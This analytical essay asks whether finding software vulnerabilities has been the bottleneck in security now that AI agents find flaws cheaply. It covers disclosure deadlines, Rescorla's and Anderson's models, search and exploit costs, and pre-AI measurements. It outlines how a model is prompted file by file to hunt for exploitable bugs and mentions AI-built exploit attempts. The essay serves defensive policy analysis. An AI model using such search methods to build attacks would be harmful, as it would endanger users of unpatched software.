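# Whether finding software vulnerabilities has been the bottleneck in information security, and what changes if AI removes it

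## What finding, reporting and fixing a software vulnerability involves

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another person's files or running commands on their machine. Nearly every large program has some. For decades, people in security assumed that unknown vulnerabilities were hard to find. Companies paid rewards to outsiders who reported them, governments bought them in secret, and a researcher could build a reputation by finding a handful a year. AI agents now find vulnerabilities cheaply and in large numbers. These agents are language models that plan and carry out a task with tools such as a code editor and a debugger.

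After someone finds a software vulnerability, someone has to confirm it, report it to the software's maintainers and fix it, and then everyone who runs the software has to install the fix to be protected. If one of these later steps has always been the bottleneck, using AI to find flaws faster will mostly add to the backlog at that step. If discovery has been the bottleneck, security could improve a great deal, although attackers can use the same AI tools.

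### One flaw, from discovery to deployment

Picparse, an invented example, is a free, open-source library (code that other programs build in) for opening image files. Two volunteers maintain it in their evenings, and a phone maker, a photo-sharing website and a manufacturer of hospital scanners all use it. To open an image, picparse multiplies the width by the height stated in the file and reserves one byte of memory for each pixel. The programmer stored the result in a 32-bit number, which restarts from zero after 4,294,967,295. An image with a stated width of 65,536 and a height of 65,537 needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, but picparse reserves only 65,536. It then copies pixels past the end of that space, overwriting whatever the program kept next to it. An attacker who chooses the pixels carefully may be able to take over the program.

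A researcher might discover this by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. An AI agent can do either. The finder's employer usually pays for the work, or the finder works unpaid in the hope of a reward. The main constraints are skilled hours and whether anyone happens to look at this file. So far the finder has only a candidate, a suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked. The multiplication looks wrong, but some other part of picparse may reject enormous images before they reach it.

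The finder settles this by validating the flaw, which here means making an image with those dimensions, opening it and watching picparse crash. Validation could take minutes for an image library, but weeks for a driver for rare hardware. CERT/CC, a US centre that helps finders and software makers deal with each other, points out that each recipient of a report may need to validate it independently, so the work tends to be repeated.

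Next the finder writes privately to the two volunteers. A good report takes effort. For the Linux operating system kernel, *Security bugs* requires the exact versions affected, a description, the relevant conditions and a way to reproduce the problem. The developers would also like a tested fix. If the volunteers never answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. For flaws reported from January 2027, the AI company Anthropic will aim to do that after 15 days without a reply, under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

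Once the report arrives, the work passes to the maintainers. They triage incoming reports, which means checking, ranking and assigning them. A false report can take as long to dismiss as a true one takes to confirm. Salaried staff do this at a software company, but at picparse it has to fit into the same few evening hours as everything else.

A one-line patch, or fix, could refuse any image whose size overflows the number, but some astronomers may have legitimate images that large. The scanner manufacturer also needs its own patch because it still uses a version from four years ago. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has several times seen an initial patch that was incomplete or introduced another vulnerability.

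Once the patch is ready, the volunteers release a new version and an advisory. They will probably also obtain a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each disclosed vulnerability an identifier, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw. The phone maker and the scanner manufacturer must still build the new picparse into their own software before their users get the fix. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, called this delay the "upstream patch gap", meaning the time when a fix exists but the companies that ship products to users have not yet adopted it.

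Deployment means installing the released patch on the machines that run the software. A website's engineers might do it in an afternoon. Phone owners often put off updates. A hospital updating a scanner has to pay for testing the new software and for a day when the scanner is out of use, and it has to find that day in its schedule. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. It could be a day for the website and a year for the hospital.

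A table in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* assigns discovery to the finder alone and deployment to the "deployer" alone, with the vendor (the software's maker) in between. Whoever pays for more discovery generally neither controls deployment nor bears its costs.

### Where the attacker's path leaves the defender's

An attacker who finds the picparse flaw also has to validate it. The attacker then doesn't have to write a report or wait for volunteers, but does have other work to do.

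Part of that work is developing the exploit, a program or procedure that uses the vulnerability to attack. Crashing picparse is easy, but controlling exactly what it overwrites and getting round the protections of the phone's operating system may take much longer and may require a second vulnerability. Project Zero has argued that its published reports seldom give attackers much, because a typical report covers only one part of what an attack needs and the rest takes substantial research. The attacker must also choose a target that uses picparse and has something worth taking, and get the image onto its machines. The attacker then has to move from one compromised program into the rest of the network and steal or lock up data before anyone notices. Any of these steps can limit how many attacks succeed. An attacker can also log in with a stolen password, without using a software flaw.

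The flaw is a zero-day while the volunteers do not know about it or have not yet fixed it. Once it is public or fixed, it becomes an N-day on every machine that still lacks the patch. An attacker can use an N-day without having to discover a flaw. Comparing the old and new versions of picparse will show where the volunteers added the size check. Project Zero therefore regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to publishing the flaw, even when nobody has labelled the patch as a security fix. The hospital's scanner may be in most danger after the volunteers release the patch and before the hospital installs it.

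The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities known to have been used in real attacks, called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to rank their patching by four criteria: whether the machine is exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them. If a flaw meets all four, the agency must fix it within three days and look for signs that an attacker got in first, the news site CyberScoop reported. Low-risk flaws can wait, since agencies cannot install every patch at once.

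### Why disclosure has a deadline

The picparse finder used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a vulnerability privately and publishes it only after the maker has had time to fix it, commonly 90 days. This period of secrecy is called the embargo.

Project Zero's researchers once let vendors choose when flaws were disclosed. Over more than a decade of doing so, many fixes took over six months and some never came. A fixed deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, but it also means that the finder will sometimes publish a flaw before a fix exists. Project Zero defended this by saying that it happened rarely, and that anyone able to turn one of its reports into a working attack could probably have built one without the report. Keeping flaws secret was also dangerous, because attackers were finding some of the same ones.

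That last point is about rediscovery, the independent finding of the same vulnerability by a second party. A 90-day embargo makes sense if rediscovery within 90 days is unlikely. Suppose the chance that somebody else finds the picparse flaw is 5% a year. Then the chance that it happens during the embargo is a little over 1%, and the volunteers may as well take their time. If the chance is 5% a week, it rises to about 48%, and even a 30-day embargo fails about one time in five. (These rates are invented, and a second finder need not be an attacker.)

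In November 2026 two of the organisations that report many flaws announced shorter disclosure deadlines because they no longer assumed that a flaw found by one searcher would stay hidden from others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. From January 2027 the company will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Project Zero's new schedule, announced three days earlier in Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), keeps 90 days for now, drops to 60 in February 2027 and reaches 30 in January 2028. Neither announcement included a measured rate of rediscovery.

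The Linux kernel developers go further and tell reporters to treat any bug found with AI assistance as already public, because several researchers tend to report the same one, often on the same day. For other flaws, they allow a delay of seven days, or exceptionally 14, after a fix exists. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, quotes another maintainer, Jeremy Stanley, who was "sorely tempted" to stop handling such reports under embargo.

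A shorter deadline does not make anyone faster, though. Vendors warned Project Zero that shortening the deadline abruptly would expose users while repair processes were still improving, and that some companies would stop trying if they could not meet the new date. They also expected engineers to fix flaws with a deadline ahead of worse flaws without one. Anthropic will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, which would probably cover the hospital scanner.

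The two organisations also disagree about how soon to publish full technical details after a patch is released. Anthropic will generally hold them back for 30 days so that users can install the patch. Project Zero used to do the same but has stopped because, as Silvanovich argued, attackers can now work out the details from the patch almost immediately and the wait creates a false sense of secrecy. Both set a much shorter deadline when attackers are already using a flaw. Project Zero has given vendors seven days in such cases, and Anthropic aims for the same.

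### A test for bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the step in a process whose capacity limits the output of the whole, so output rises only when that step's capacity increases. One way to test whether a step is a bottleneck is to double its capacity, leave the other steps unchanged and see whether the outcome improves. This test is stricter than looking for the step with the longest queue, which is what people often mean by the word.

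Suppose the picparse volunteers have 28 hours a month between them. They receive eight valid reports, each of which takes an hour to check and five hours to fix. Checking takes eight hours, and the remaining 20 are enough for four fixes. If discovery doubles, checking 16 reports takes 16 hours, and the remaining 12 are enough for only two fixes and part of a third. The volunteers complete fewer fixes because the same people do the checking and the fixing. If their hours double instead and they receive the original eight reports, they can fix all eight with eight hours to spare. Discovery is then the bottleneck, because they have no reported vulnerabilities left to fix.

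The answer also depends on whether one measures the number of fixes or how well users are protected. If the extra eight reports include a flaw far more dangerous than the others, and the volunteers spot it and fix it first, two fixes may protect users better than four did.

The best-known statement of the bottleneck claim comes from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for securing important software. Anthropic argues that the speed of finding vulnerabilities used to limit progress in software security, and that the speed of verifying, disclosing and patching them limits it now. A backlog of confirmed but unpatched flaws in 2026 is good evidence about the present but weak evidence about the past. Testing the claim about the past would require knowing what happened in earlier years when discovery grew but verification, disclosure and patching did not.

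### Three claims that sound like one

"Discovery was the bottleneck" can mean at least three things:

- (a) Discovery limited how many flaws became known.
- (b) Discovery limited how secure systems were.
- (c) Discovery limited how much attackers could do.

The first two claims are about discovery by defenders, and the way to test them is to ask what would change if defenders found twice as many vulnerabilities. The third is about discovery by attackers. Any one of the three can be true while the other two are false.

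Suppose twice as many researchers start reading the code of image libraries, and twice as many CVE records appear. The hospital installs no more patches than before, and the criminals who break into it use old flaws and stolen passwords. In this case, only claim (a) is true.

An example of (b) alone is a company whose repair team publishes 20 fixes a month, however many reports it receives. Doubling the reports does not change the number of fixes published, but it lets the team pick the 20 worst flaws from a longer list, which makes customers with automatic updates safer. Attackers now have to use weaker flaws. Finding more flaws themselves would not have helped them, because in this example they already had more exploits than people to use them.

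Claim (c) fits an espionage group that wants to get into organisations that install every patch within days. N-days are useless to it, so it needs zero-days. Finding them takes most of its effort, and finding twice as many would give it more victims. Meanwhile, nobody has time to read the defenders' own reports, so doubling those would neither increase the number of known flaws nor make anyone safer.

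AI agents help both attackers and defenders find more vulnerabilities. The net effect on security depends on how quickly attackers can exploit them and how quickly defenders can report and fix them, which can't be determined from a rise in the number of known flaws.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Until 2026, nobody could come close to running the doubling test on real software. That year, Anthropic and about 50 partners reported finding more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities with one model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the number of publicly disclosed flaws rose. Maintainers, companies and governments had to decide whether to spend on finding more vulnerabilities or on the steps that follow, and shorter disclosure deadlines forced some of those decisions.

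Different claims need different kinds of evidence. Economic arguments and formal models predict what cheaper discovery should do under stated assumptions. Measurements from before AI agents help show whether discovery was scarce. Controlled tests show what agents can find, fix and exploit when researchers already know the answers, and large searches of real software show how many findings survive checking and lead to a patch. Maintainers and coordinators can describe which steps have backlogs. Public vulnerability records are mostly evidence about claim (a), while assessing (b) and (c) requires investigations of actual attacks and data on how fast organisations install patches. Evaluations of defences that do not depend on fixing bugs one by one are also relevant, since a system that can contain an intrusion may stay safe even with the picparse flaw unfixed.

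## Arguments and models of what cheaper discovery should do

### The case that skilled attention was scarce

Thomas Ptacek found and exploited vulnerabilities for a living for 15 years. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), he argues that software stayed safe partly because of good engineering and partly because of a shortage of highly skilled people willing to look for vulnerabilities in it.

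For example, top researchers learned exactly how font libraries lay out their memory so that they could attack web browsers. Browsers run font code on data from strangers, and that code gave attackers the control they needed for a reliable exploit. Nobody would learn these memory layouts for their own sake, but browsers are valuable and prestigious targets. Ptacek reckons that researchers have spent 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on slow jigsaw puzzles like this.

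The best researchers worked on the Chrome browser because a reliable exploit for it was worth more than the ransom a criminal could collect by breaking into a router, printer or database. Those systems got far less attention, although every regional bank and hospital chain runs them, and IT departments came to treat their weaknesses as a tolerable risk.

AI agents make this kind of attention easier to get. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told Ptacek how he searches a project with the model Claude Opus 4.6. A short script goes through the source files and prompts the model to find an exploitable vulnerability, starting from each file in turn. Changing the starting file leads the model to explore the code differently. Carlini then gives each report back to the model in a new run and asks it to check whether the flaw is exploitable. Ptacek puts the success rate of this procedure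 at almost 100%. In Ghost, a program for publishing websites, it found an SQL injection flaw, which lets an outsider send commands to a site's database.

If Ptacek is right, scarce discovery limited both how many flaws became known and how much attackers could do, which are claims (a) and (c). Easier discovery would then remove the protection that this scarcity happened to give printers and routers. Ptacek worries less about browsers and phones, which have expert staff and update automatically. Somebody has to drive to some of the other devices and press a button to patch them.

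Two of the veterans Ptacek consulted had doubts. One, at a large vendor, expected layered defences such as sandboxes, which confine a program so that taking it over gains an attacker little, to keep exploits difficult even when flaws are easy to find. The other pointed out that nobody has written down many of the best techniques, so models may not be able to reproduce them. In *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, the security blogger Jericho (2026) replies to the first that a sandbox does nothing about an SQL injection flaw in a website connected to the company's main database. He adds that most hacking doesn't need the kind of flaw that sells for a million dollars, and that professional testers regularly take over company networks with old, familiar methods. But if attackers were getting in that easily, a shortage of newly found flaws wasn't holding them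 back much.

It also matters why the flaws stayed hidden. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, argues that they are often simple to spot for anyone who happens to be reading the right source code, which fits Ptacek's account. Niels Provos, who has worked on security for 30 years, gives a counterexample from his own code. In 1998 he added networking code to OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful review, and the code contained a bug that could crash the whole machine. Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, recounts that the bug survived for 27 years, until Anthropic's Mythos model found it in April 2026. Many skilled people had looked at OpenBSD by then. But Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that a bug's age shows only that nobody had fixed it in public. Private exploit teams have searched the same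 programs for decades and may have known about it.

### Companies that already had more flaws than they could fix

Provos, who has run security at the payments company Stripe, is more concerned with the companies that have to install the fixes. Each new CVE record brings more checking and another repair ticket, and the queue never empties. In an interview with the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Provos said that companies already have more vulnerabilities than they can manage, so a large number of new ones changes their overall situation very little. He thinks writing a patch is much easier than knowing that it won't break something customers depend on.

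The Reformed Analyst, a newsletter whose author replied directly to Ptacek, makes a similar argument. Raw findings were already too plentiful to be useful, and many vendors make their living by sorting them for customers. (The author writes marketing material for such vendors, so has some interest in sorting being the hard part.)

Provos and Ptacek disagree less than they appear to. Provos accepts that patching worked as a defence only while human labour limited how fast bugs were found. Discovery now grows with how much companies and attackers spend on AI, but the capacity to install patches doesn't. A hospital can have a thousand patches waiting to be installed and also own a printer that no skilled attacker has examined.

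How much attackers gain from easier discovery depends on which flaws the thousand waiting patches fix. If attackers can reach and exploit many of those flaws, finding new ones more easily gives them little. If most of the flaws are in features the hospital never uses, a newly found flaw in the printer could be the first one useful to them. Neither Provos nor the newsletters give figures on this. Provos would rather companies spent on controls that limit the damage whichever flaw an attacker finds.

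### Whether flaws are sparse or plentiful

An older dispute is about what defenders gain by finding flaws. It mattered in practice to the US government in 2014, because its spies and military hackers had to decide whether to report the flaws they found or keep them for attacks. Schneier's *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014) argued that the answer depends on how many flaws there are.

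If flaws are sparse, American and Chinese searchers will tend to find the same ones. Each fix then deprives someone of a flaw they could have used in an attack, and defenders can hope to fix most of the flaws that exist. If flaws are plentiful, the two countries will mostly find different ones. Fixing the flaws Americans find will then leave China with almost all of the ones it has found, and criminals will find new flaws as easily as before.

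Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but still favoured fixing nearly all of them, because some are much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, went unnoticed for two years, and then two researchers found it independently within two days of each other. So even when there are many flaws, two searchers may find the same ones, perhaps because they use the same tools or have read the same article about a new kind of mistake.

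Dan Geer, another security expert, made a more ambitious proposal in a keynote at the 2014 Black Hat security conference. The US government would offer ten times any competing bid for every vulnerability on the market and then publish them all, according to Threatpost's *Dan Geer Security at the Forefront of Policy Decisions*. High prices would draw more people into searching, and publication would make rivals' stockpiles worthless, according to a passage quoted in the mailing-list thread *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*. The plan would work only if vulnerabilities are sparse, because removing one out of six helps but removing one out of six thousand does almost nothing.

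It could also have left fewer people to repair software. *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, from HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, warns that very high rewards would tempt developers and testers to leave their own software and hunt for bugs in it instead, with nobody paying for the repairs. In a simulation of the market that HackerOne worked on with academics, rewards mainly removed the flaws that were easy to find, as eWeek's *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* reported.

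AI agents make a version of Geer's plan affordable without hiring anyone away from repair work. They also give attackers and defenders similar tools, so the two sides should find more of the same flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws there are, though, and Schneier still lists that number among the main unknowns in a later essay about AI, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*.

### When reporting a flaw does harm

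In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), security engineer Eric Rescorla examines what follows if flaws are plentiful. He considers a researcher who has just found a flaw that nobody else knows about.

If the researcher reports it, the maker publishes a fix, and attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement. They break into machines whose owners are slow to install the fix. Call the cost of those break-ins Q. If the researcher keeps quiet, one possibility is that nobody finds the flaw again and it does no harm. The other, with probability p, is that an attacker finds it and uses it in secret for a while, at cost P. Eventually somebody notices, the maker publishes a fix, and the cost Q follows anyway. Reporting the flaw therefore reduces the expected damage only if

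p(P + Q) > Q.

If secret attacks do a tenth as much damage as the public ones that follow, p has to be above 91% for reporting to be worthwhile. If the two do equal damage, p has to be above 50%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less damage than public ones, since few people know about the flaw at that stage and heavy use would give it away.

To estimate p, Rescorla asked whether years of searching had made flaws harder to find. Data from a public vulnerability database, up to May 2003, showed no reliable sign that discovery was slowing in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. The pool of flaws might be so large that p was close to zero. On the reading most favourable to flaw-hunters, people found half of the flaws within about two and a half years. Even then, delaying the damage had some value, so with future costs discounted at 3% a year, reporting a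 flaw was worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker was at least 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher.

Rescorla recommended putting somewhat less effort into finding flaws and more into installing patches and recovering from attacks. But he thought research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

Critics challenged the assumption that people find flaws in random order. On a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla replied that the question was open and that few people had studied it. Ozment (2005) repeated the analysis with a better data set and found inconclusive evidence that searching may deplete the flaws in a product.

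Rescorla's inequality has held up better than the numbers he put into it. When thousands of people run the same few models over the same code, p could be high. Anthropic and Project Zero have shortened their deadlines on that assumption, though most direct measurements of rediscovery predate AI agents. Q varies greatly between products. It is small for a phone that updates itself overnight, so reporting a flaw is an easy choice. It is large for a hospital scanner that goes unpatched for a year, and it grows as attackers get faster at working out flaws from fixes. Reporting a scanner flaw could do more harm than good unless somebody else was almost certain to find it.

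### Why easier searching might help both sides equally

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally under certain ideal conditions. The same argument applies to anything else that makes flaws easier to find.

Some bugs turn up in minutes and others take years. Let r be the chance that a given bug shows up in any one test. The chance that it is still hidden after t tests is about e^(−rt), so it adds r × e^(−rt) to the chance that the next test finds something. In a large program whose bugs have many different values of r, these contributions add up to roughly K/t, where K depends on how well the programmers wrote the code. So doubling the amount of testing halves the rate at which an attacker will find bugs.

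Suppose that bugs had always been ten times easier to find. The testers would have done the equivalent of 10t old tests, so the chance that one more old test finds a bug would be K/(10t). But an attacker would also do the equivalent of ten old tests in the time that one used to take, so the attacker's rate of success would be 10 × K/(10t), which is K/t again.

AI agents arrived after most of today's software had already been tested without them. When searching becomes ten times easier, attackers' rate of success immediately jumps from K/t to 10K/t. To bring it back down, defenders have to raise their total testing from t hours to the equivalent of 10t hours with the old tools. Each hour with the new tools counts for ten, so they need 0.9t more hours, nearly as much time as they have spent so far. Running many agents at once could compress that testing into weeks, but the repairs would be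 harder to speed up. In Anderson's model, each tenfold increase in total testing turns up the same number of bugs, so catching up would mean fixing as many bugs as people found in the last nine-tenths of all previous testing.

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later version of the argument, Anderson lists the conditions under which easier bug-finding helps attackers and defenders equally. There must be enough bugs for the statistics to work, the bugs must be independent and similarly distributed, people must find them at random, and developers must fix each one as soon as someone finds it. Anderson didn't think the real world met these conditions, and used them to identify what gives one side an advantage.

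The assumption that flaws are fixed immediately is the most obviously false. One study of IBM's mainframe software found that the company fixed a bug the eighth time customers reported it. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame. Customers may also have good reason to delay installing a fix that could stop an important system from working.

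Bugs aren't independent either, because finding one can lead people to others. For about 20 years, hardly anyone examined the machines that protect bank-card PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Something similar could happen when AI agents start examining the neglected devices that worry Ptacek.

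A very large number of rare bugs favours attackers even when everyone is equally skilled. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to find. An attacker needs only one, which takes about a thousand hours to find. A defender who works for a million hours finds about a thousand bugs, and the chance that these include the attacker's bug is roughly 0.1%. Making both sides ten times faster cuts the attacker's wait to 100 hours and raises the defender's chance to only 1%. The defender does well only if searching becomes fast enough to find most of the million bugs and those bugs are then fixed.

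### A worked example with attackers' stock of flaws

Some invented numbers make it easier to see how the total number of flaws and the repair rate interact. Suppose a set of programs contains N flaws, all equally easy to find. Attackers find a of them and defenders find d. Defenders fix a share f of the ones they find and get the fixes installed everywhere. The two sides search independently, so the fixes remove a fraction fd/N of what the attackers found. The attackers keep

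a(1 − fd/N).

At first attackers find 10 flaws and defenders find 100. Then AI makes both sides ten times better, so they find 100 and 1,000.

| Total flaws (N) | Share of defenders' finds fixed and installed (f) | Attackers' stock before | Attackers' stock after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 9.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 9.75 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 9.9 | 91 |

When flaws are sparse and defenders fix nearly all of them, attackers gain almost nothing from the tenfold improvement. This no longer holds if the repair rate is low or the pool of flaws is larger.

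Attackers' stock of flaws can also rise before it falls. With 1,000 flaws and a 90% repair rate, it climbs to about 28 when both sides are between five and six times better at finding flaws, then falls to 10. If AI keeps improving until both sides find all 1,000 flaws, attackers keep the 100 that a 90% repair rate leaves unfixed. Defenders would have to fix about 99% to leave attackers no better off than at the start.

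These calculations hold f constant, which is optimistic. Suppose instead that defenders can fix only 90 flaws however many they find, as Provos's account of the never-ending queue suggests. When they find 1,000, f drops to 9% and the attackers' stock rises from 9.1 to 91. Doubling d then achieves nothing, so repair is the bottleneck by the test in the previous section. If f stays constant as d rises, doubling d helps exactly as much as doubling f.

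The assumption of independent searching matters just as much. If both sides use similar models in the case with 10,000 flaws, so that the defenders' 1,000 finds include all 100 of the attackers', and the defenders repair 90% of what they find, the attackers keep 10 flaws instead of 91. The defenders don't need to find every flaw if they find the ones that attackers are about to find.

The example leaves out severity, so it doesn't count the benefit of fixing the worst flaws first. It also leaves out new flaws in the code that programmers add every day, often with AI. Anderson expected newly added code to have the most influence on a program's reliability. If developers search new code before releasing it, they can remove flaws without users having to install patches.

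The most serious omission is time. An attacker may need a flaw for only one afternoon, and other attackers can use a published fix to find it. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, modelled the race between patching and exploitation for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. When users in the model adopted patches five times faster, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities fell by about 25%, according to CSET's summary of the work. When both patches and exploits could be written instantly, 30% more systems were exposed after 100 days than with the technology of the time. This is probably because attackers can use an exploit immediately, while a patch protects users only once they install it.

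### What it costs to turn a suspicion into a fix

Cheap discovery can mean several things, because a candidate, a confirmed flaw and an installed fix all cost different amounts. Pesoli and colleagues divide the cost of a search into five parts: generating candidates, checking them, showing how much harm they could do, preparing a patch with tests, and the maintainers' work of reviewing and releasing it. The cost of each confirmed vulnerability, before the last three parts, is

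(cost of generating + cost of checking) ÷ (number of candidates × share that are real).

Their main example is a search of Mozilla's Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6, the model that Carlini used. Over two weeks, Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 separate reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities and rated 14 of those as high severity. About one in five reports was therefore accepted as a vulnerability, far below the near-perfect rate that Ptacek described. The two rates may not measure the same thing, since a report can describe a real bug that isn't a security problem.

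Anthropic didn't publish what the search cost, so Pesoli and colleagues estimated it using plausible figures. They assumed that running the model cost $5,000 to $20,000, and that an expert charging $100 to $250 an hour spent half an hour to two hours checking each report. Checking all 112 reports would then cost $5,600 to $56,000. Together, running the model and checking the reports would cost about $480 to $3,450 per accepted vulnerability.

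Checking could therefore cost as much as finding, or several times more, but the ranges are too wide to show which costs more. If running the model became free, the total cost would fall by anywhere from 8% to 78%. Across the whole range, a higher acceptance rate lowers the cost per accepted vulnerability, which would have halved if Mozilla had accepted 44 of the 112 reports.

The price of finding a single flaw is also easy to misquote. The run in which Mythos found Provos's OpenBSD bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Anthropic's thousand runs cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that this is no more than about $420 to $830 per finding, excluding the cost of people's time to check them. They also warn that organisations rarely publish their failed searches, so typical costs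 may be higher.

Anthropic can buy another thousand runs immediately, but nobody can buy more time from a volunteer who has a job and a family. Pesoli and colleagues would therefore judge a search by the accepted fixes it produces per hour of maintainers' time. They want whoever runs the search to pay for the checking and to send a tested patch with each report. The two picparse volunteers had 28 hours a month and needed six for each flaw. If a good report cut that to an hour and a half, they could deal with 16 flaws in 24 hours of work.

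### A flaw is not yet an attack

Attackers also have costs after discovery. In 2024 the exploit buyer Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for ways into an iPhone, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome. By comparison, Google paid a total of a little over $17 million in 2025 to everyone who reported flaws to it. Pesoli and colleagues stress that the exploit buyers were paying for an exclusive, reliable method that works on current phones without the owner noticing, rather than for a bug. Such a method often takes several flaws in combination.

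These prices are good evidence that working exploits were scarce, but they don't show whether that was because flaws were hard to find or hard to combine into a working exploit. People in the trade said prices rose because better-protected products made exploits more complex and slower to build, which suggests that combining flaws was at least part of the difficulty.

In a small test of this step during its work on Firefox, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to build exploits and produced two crude ones. Both worked only in a test version of the browser with some protections removed, and Firefox's other defences would have stopped them in normal use. The experiment used one model in early 2026, so it is weak evidence of what exploits cost now.

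Even attackers who have a working exploit may have easier methods available. Someone who wants to tamper with a popular software package can try to break into the server that distributes it, buy a stolen password, trick a maintainer into handing one over, or bribe an insider. Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers take the cheapest reliable route, so cheaper discovery changes their behaviour only where it makes an exploit cheaper than the alternatives. The espionage group in claim (c)'s example could be such a case.

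The groups that can afford zero-days tend to use them quietly, against targets that rarely appear in public incident reports. The many break-ins with stolen passwords therefore don't show that zero-days hardly matter.

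## Measurements from before AI agents

Anderson's model and Rescorla's inequality depend on how fast searching uses up a program's flaws, how often two people find the same flaw, and how long users stay exposed once a fix exists. Researchers had been trying to measure these for about 20 years before AI agents arrived. Few set out to ask whether discovery was the bottleneck, but their results are the nearest thing to a historical test of that question. If discovery was limiting security, extra searching should have led to more fixes, and those fixes should have reached users in time to protect them.

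### Whether searching uses up the flaws

Rescorla found no reliable sign that flaws were running out, but he had to estimate when each flaw was introduced. His database listed the versions of a program that each flaw affected, so he used the release date of the oldest affected version. He dated 1,391 flaws this way, grouped them by year of introduction, and checked whether discoveries in each group declined over time. For flaws introduced between 1997 and 2000, the only clear decline was in the 1999 group. He also found that serious flaws ran out no faster than minor ones.

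Vulnerability reports can make an old flaw look new, because the people who file them often test only recent versions. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) instead dated 140 flaws in OpenBSD by hand, using seven and a half years of changes to the code to find when each flaw was introduced and when it was fixed. The main test used only flaws already present in the May 1998 version, because flaws in newer code could hide a decline in reports of old ones. Reports of the old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. According to a statistical model fitted to the data, the expected wait for the next report rose from about 20 days to about 42, and people had found roughly two-thirds of the old flaws by the end of the period.

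Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were searching. Reports may have fallen because the easy flaws were gone, or because researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD. OpenBSD is also unusual because its developers put security first. Ozment and Schechter chose it for that reason, since if flaws weren't running out there, they presumably weren't running out in less careful projects either. A decline in OpenBSD's reported flaws is therefore weak evidence about software that nobody audits.

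In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added 1,630 flaws in Firefox. They concluded that the number of remaining flaws was still falling in OpenBSD and also falling in Firefox, although today's developers didn't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no overall rise or fall in security bugs across projects, but strong trends in both directions within individual projects.

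The number of reports also depends on how many people work on a project. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked for the diminishing returns that economic models predict. In Mozilla's software, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people writing them. Adding people may have led to more fixes, or more people may have been needed because there were more flaws to fix.

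OpenSSL, the encryption software that contained Heartbleed, is a more telling case. By the end of 2016, its developers were making three times as many changes a month as before the flaw became public in 2014, and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). When software has few known flaws, it may be because nobody has looked very hard. The OpenSSL case comes close to the doubling test, but the project's capacity to change its code grew along with the searching, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from discovery alone.

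Anderson's model can explain both the flat counts and the falling ones. If the total amount of testing doubles every year, people find the same number of flaws each year, but if testers put in the same hours every year, the count falls. So a count of reports can't show how many flaws are left unless somebody also records the testing effort.

### How long a flaw survives

It is easier to measure how old a flaw is than how many flaws remain undiscovered. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, linked 5,914 CVE records from 11 open-source projects to the code changes that fixed them. For each fix, they looked up when programmers had last altered the lines involved, and used a weighted average of those dates to estimate when the flaw entered the code. The estimate can be wrong by years for a single flaw, so they used it only for averages.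 When they checked the method against 1,171 flaws whose origin was known, it overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days.

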